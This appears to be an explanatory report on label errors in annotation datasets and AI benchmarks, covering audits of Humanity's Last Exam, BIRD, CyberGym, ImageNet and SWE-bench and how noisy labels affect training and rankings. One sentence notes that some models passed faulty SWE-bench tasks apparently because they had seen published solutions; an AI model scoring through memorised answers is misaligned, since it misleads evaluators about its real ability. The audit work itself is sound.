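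The 138 tasks were not a random sample, so 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole set. But the faulty tasks among them, about 82, are already 16% of the 500. A record of many failed attempts by a strong model, which the first reviewers didn't have, probably made the faults easier to see. A buyer of annotations can apply this by asking a few people who know what the data is for, but haven't read the guidelines, to label a small random sample. Where they consistently differ from the annotators, the guidelines may be wrong.

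### When there is no single right answer

Some items have several defensible answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives an example from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for AI models. The answer to one question about metal fatigue depends on the maximum number of load cycles. The answer key uses 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard, and a model that uses it loses the point.

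Many dataset makers treat disagreement between annotators as noise to remove. They need one label per item, and they can argue that most disagreements come from fatigue or unclear rules. Klie and colleagues accept that some items have no single true label, but argue that it is often much easier to decide whether a particular label is wrong.

Others think disagreement is information worth keeping. If 60% of people find a joke offensive, labeling it "offensive" leaves out the other 40%, and better guidelines would only teach annotators to conceal the difference. Wu cites research on preference data, in which annotators choose the better of two chatbot replies. The research found diverging preferences in over 30% of examples and attributed them to systematic factors rather than chance.

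The first camp can respond that a minority answer isn't always a considered opinion, and Wu's own experiment supports this. Fifty people chose between replies and explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the rejected reply as the chosen one, and people failed to notice the switch 91% of the time. Many of their preferences were probably weak, but the page showed only one reply, so people may have forgotten the other.

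Disagreement between annotators therefore comes partly from their errors and partly from ambiguity in the task. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) proposes a small test with human annotators to estimate how ambiguous the task is before attributing disagreement to annotator error.

Whether a batch passes can depend on the choice between the two views. Suppose an audit covers 200 comments, of which 160 have a clear answer and 40 are contested. The inspector disagrees with the label on 6 clear comments and 14 contested ones.

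| View of disagreement | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Any label that differs from the inspector's final answer | 20/200 = 10% |
| Information | A label that no reasonable reading supports | 6/200 = 3%, with 20% of items reported as contested |

With a limit of 5%, the batch fails under the first view and passes under the second. But the 3% doesn't show whether the answers to the contested items represent the people whose views the buyer wants. That depends on who the annotators were and how many answered each item. If three of five annotators call a joke offensive, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of people like them who would also call it offensive runs from 15% to 95%.

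Published error rates for preference data need particular caution because there is no ground truth to check them against. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 1.4% of the labels in one common dataset and 6.1% in another are noise. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), which points out the lack of ground truth, could not measure how many bad labels its cleaning methods had found, so it judged the methods by the models trained on the cleaned data.

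Rewording an item sometimes settles which answer is right. Zhang changed the question rather than the answer in 38 of the corrections to a test about long documents. One question asked for a company's "total debt", which might or might not include leases. Adding "all debt plus all lease liabilities" fixed that but made it unclear whether to count $41 million of short-term borrowings that appeared only in a footnote. The final version names the exact lines of the balance sheet. Rewording can't give a question of taste one right answer, so the buyer has to choose between the two views before the audit.

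### What later checks found in well-known datasets

Researchers have repeatedly found errors in datasets that others had used for years. Klie and colleagues collected four estimates in their survey:

- CoNLL-2003: 6.1% of the test set, from work by Wang and colleagues in 2019 and Reiss and colleagues in 2020.
- ImageNet: 5.8%, from Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller in 2021 and Vasudevan and colleagues in 2022.
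- TACRED: 23.9%, from Stoica, Platanios and Póczos in 2021.
- GoEmotions, texts labelled by emotion: up to 30%, for which the survey's only source is an archived web page.

These figures are historical, and the one for ImageNet is out of date. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original validation labels are wrong. A third of the images contain objects from several classes, and 3.8% contain no object from any of the 1,000. Their count is higher because they examined all the images afresh and applied a different standard by revising the class definitions, not because the labels got worse.

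Even two complete relabellings by people don't give the same result. Guo compared the new relabelling with one from 2020, which puts the error rate at 15.7%. The two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images. Reports of an error rate should therefore include the checkers' rules, because a difference of a few points between two audits may only reflect different rules.

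Errors also spread when people build new datasets from old ones. Land (2026) writes in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that benchmark labels are frozen at release and copied, errors included, into later benchmarks. A buyer who orders new annotations for an existing collection should therefore audit the inherited labels too.

### Errors in current AI benchmarks

Recent re-examinations have found high error rates in tests that AI developers use to compare their models. The effect on scores varies a great deal:

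| Benchmark | Finding | Effect on scores or rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Of 2,500 questions, 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain | Scores up by 7.8 to 11.5 points; order of seven models unchanged |
| BIRD | 52.8% of 498 examples wrong | Agents moved by up to nine places on 100 corrected examples |
| CyberGym | Inconsistent materials in 22.4% of 1,507 tasks | Pass rate down from 85.3% to 78.8% under stricter scoring |
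| ImageNet | About 12% of labels wrong | Accuracy up by 0.05 to 6.1 points |

For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check and repair Humanity's Last Exam. Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. On questions where the team changed the text or the answer, models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. The models' ranking stayed the same because the same bad questions had lowered all their scores, though GPT-5.2's gap to the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, shrank from 7.1 to 4.9 points. Experts made the final decisions but consulted answers from AI models, so part of the gain may come from moving the answer key closer to the answers models tend to give.

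Jin and Zhu tested 16 agents on a random 100 examples from BIRD, before and after correcting the examples, and the ranking changed. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. With 100 examples, each score has a margin of error of about nine points, so the exact places are uncertain, but a buyer who had chosen an agent by the original ranking could easily have picked the wrong one.

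Mistakes can also make scores too high. In CyberGym, an agent passes by finding an input that crashes a faulty program but not the repaired version. Ding and Wu examined one model's 1,286 passes and concluded that 89 had triggered a flaw other than the intended one. They lacked the evidence to decide on another ten. Thirty-nine of the 89 came from tasks whose materials showed no inconsistency. Auditing the items is therefore not enough when software grades the answers, because the grading rule can also be wrong. A language model made many of these judgments and nobody has validated them independently, so the corrected pass rate is provisional.

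Volkov and colleagues report that general-purpose models that accept both text and images scored 5 to 6 points higher on the new ImageNet labels than on the old ones. Models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2 points, probably because they had also learned quirks of the dataset's labels. EfficientNetV2, which was trained that way, beats SigLIP2-g on the old labels (87.1% to 86.7%) but trails it on the new ones (88.2% to 89.0%). Some of the gains come from the new scoring, which accepts any of several correct labels.

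A high rate of label errors doesn't always change model rankings much. Guo rescored models on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, where about a third of the images had no correct label. The best model's accuracy changed by only 1.0 point, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places. Rankings change most when the errors affect some models' scores more than others'.

Errors also limit how high a score can go. If none of the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified were solvable, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%. The best result was 80.9% in February 2026, which would leave almost no room to measure progress. Some models can pass faulty tasks anyway because they have seen the published solutions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible.

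OpenAI stopped using the test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation because an audit had found about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks broken. Software flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and five engineers then reviewed each of them. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. Neither review covered the tasks the software had not flagged, so the true share may be higher.

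### Does a lower error rate make a better model?

Removing errors from training data often improves the model, but the benefit depends on which errors are removed. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied training in which a model is rewarded when its answer matches a stored one. Earlier researchers had reported that models learned almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those supposedly wrong answers by hand and found that eight were right.

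Researchers removed the 16.4% of the dataset that was probably correct and trained on the rest, which they treated as wrong. Accuracy on mathematics tests was 8.5% to 10% lower than after training on clean data. When 10% of the answers were wrong, accuracy was 1.5% lower, and the drop grew steadily with the error rate. Five improved training methods didn't make up for it. The hand-checked sample suggests that the filter may have left some right answers in the "wrong" set. If so, training on only wrong answers would lower accuracy even more.

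Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of errors that annotators had actually made. They took 600 of BIRD's training examples and corrected the 372 that were wrong. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. This is good evidence that correcting training examples can improve a model's accuracy, at least for tasks with one checkable answer and a very high initial error rate.

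Correcting labels doesn't always improve a model. *Automated interictal epileptic spike detection from simple and noisy annotations* (2025) describes a model that detects signs of epilepsy in brain recordings. Refining the annotations changed the labels of 37% of the training segments, yet the retrained model was no better on the test data. When the researchers instead corrupted 37% of the labels at random, the model became clearly worse. They concluded that the original errors often resembled true signs of epilepsy, so the model could still learn something useful from them.

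In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026), researchers added errors to the outlines of parts of the heart in scans. A standard model still performed fairly well when the errors were random, but its outlines became much worse when the same kinds of error were systematic, such as consistently distorted boundaries.

Some consistent errors do little damage because they leave the useful part of the label intact. For example, a rater who is always a little too generous may still prefer the right chatbot reply. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score such replies. On a standard test, accuracy was 84.3% with the original data, between 80.8% and 84.6% with systematically shifted preference ratings, and 80.4% with 25% of the labels replaced at random.

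The harm from labeling errors also depends on which items contain them. Wu trained reward models on preference data with some of the choices swapped. Swapping 10% at random lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which few buyers would notice. Swapping 30% did far more damage when Wu picked the pairs that were hardest to tell apart than when the better reply was obvious. Audits are least reliable on these close pairs, because inspectors also find them hardest to judge.

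Labels with a lower error rate can produce a worse result. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a medical study with three annotators and a true treatment effect of 1.0. The annotator with random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. The other two were more accurate overall, but their errors were related to the treatment, and their estimates were further from the truth. A buyer who chose by error rate alone would have picked one of those two.

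Errors in test data can go unnoticed when the training data has the same ones. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) put the same systematic errors into both the training and test data, and the model appeared to perform well even with 25% of the labels wrong. This can happen unintentionally when the same team annotates both sets under the same guidelines.

A faulty test set may not show whether cleaning the training data improved the model. Zhu and Kang avoided this problem by evaluating their database models on a test set in which another team had corrected 161 of 498 examples. A buyer who can afford to clean only one set should usually choose the test set.
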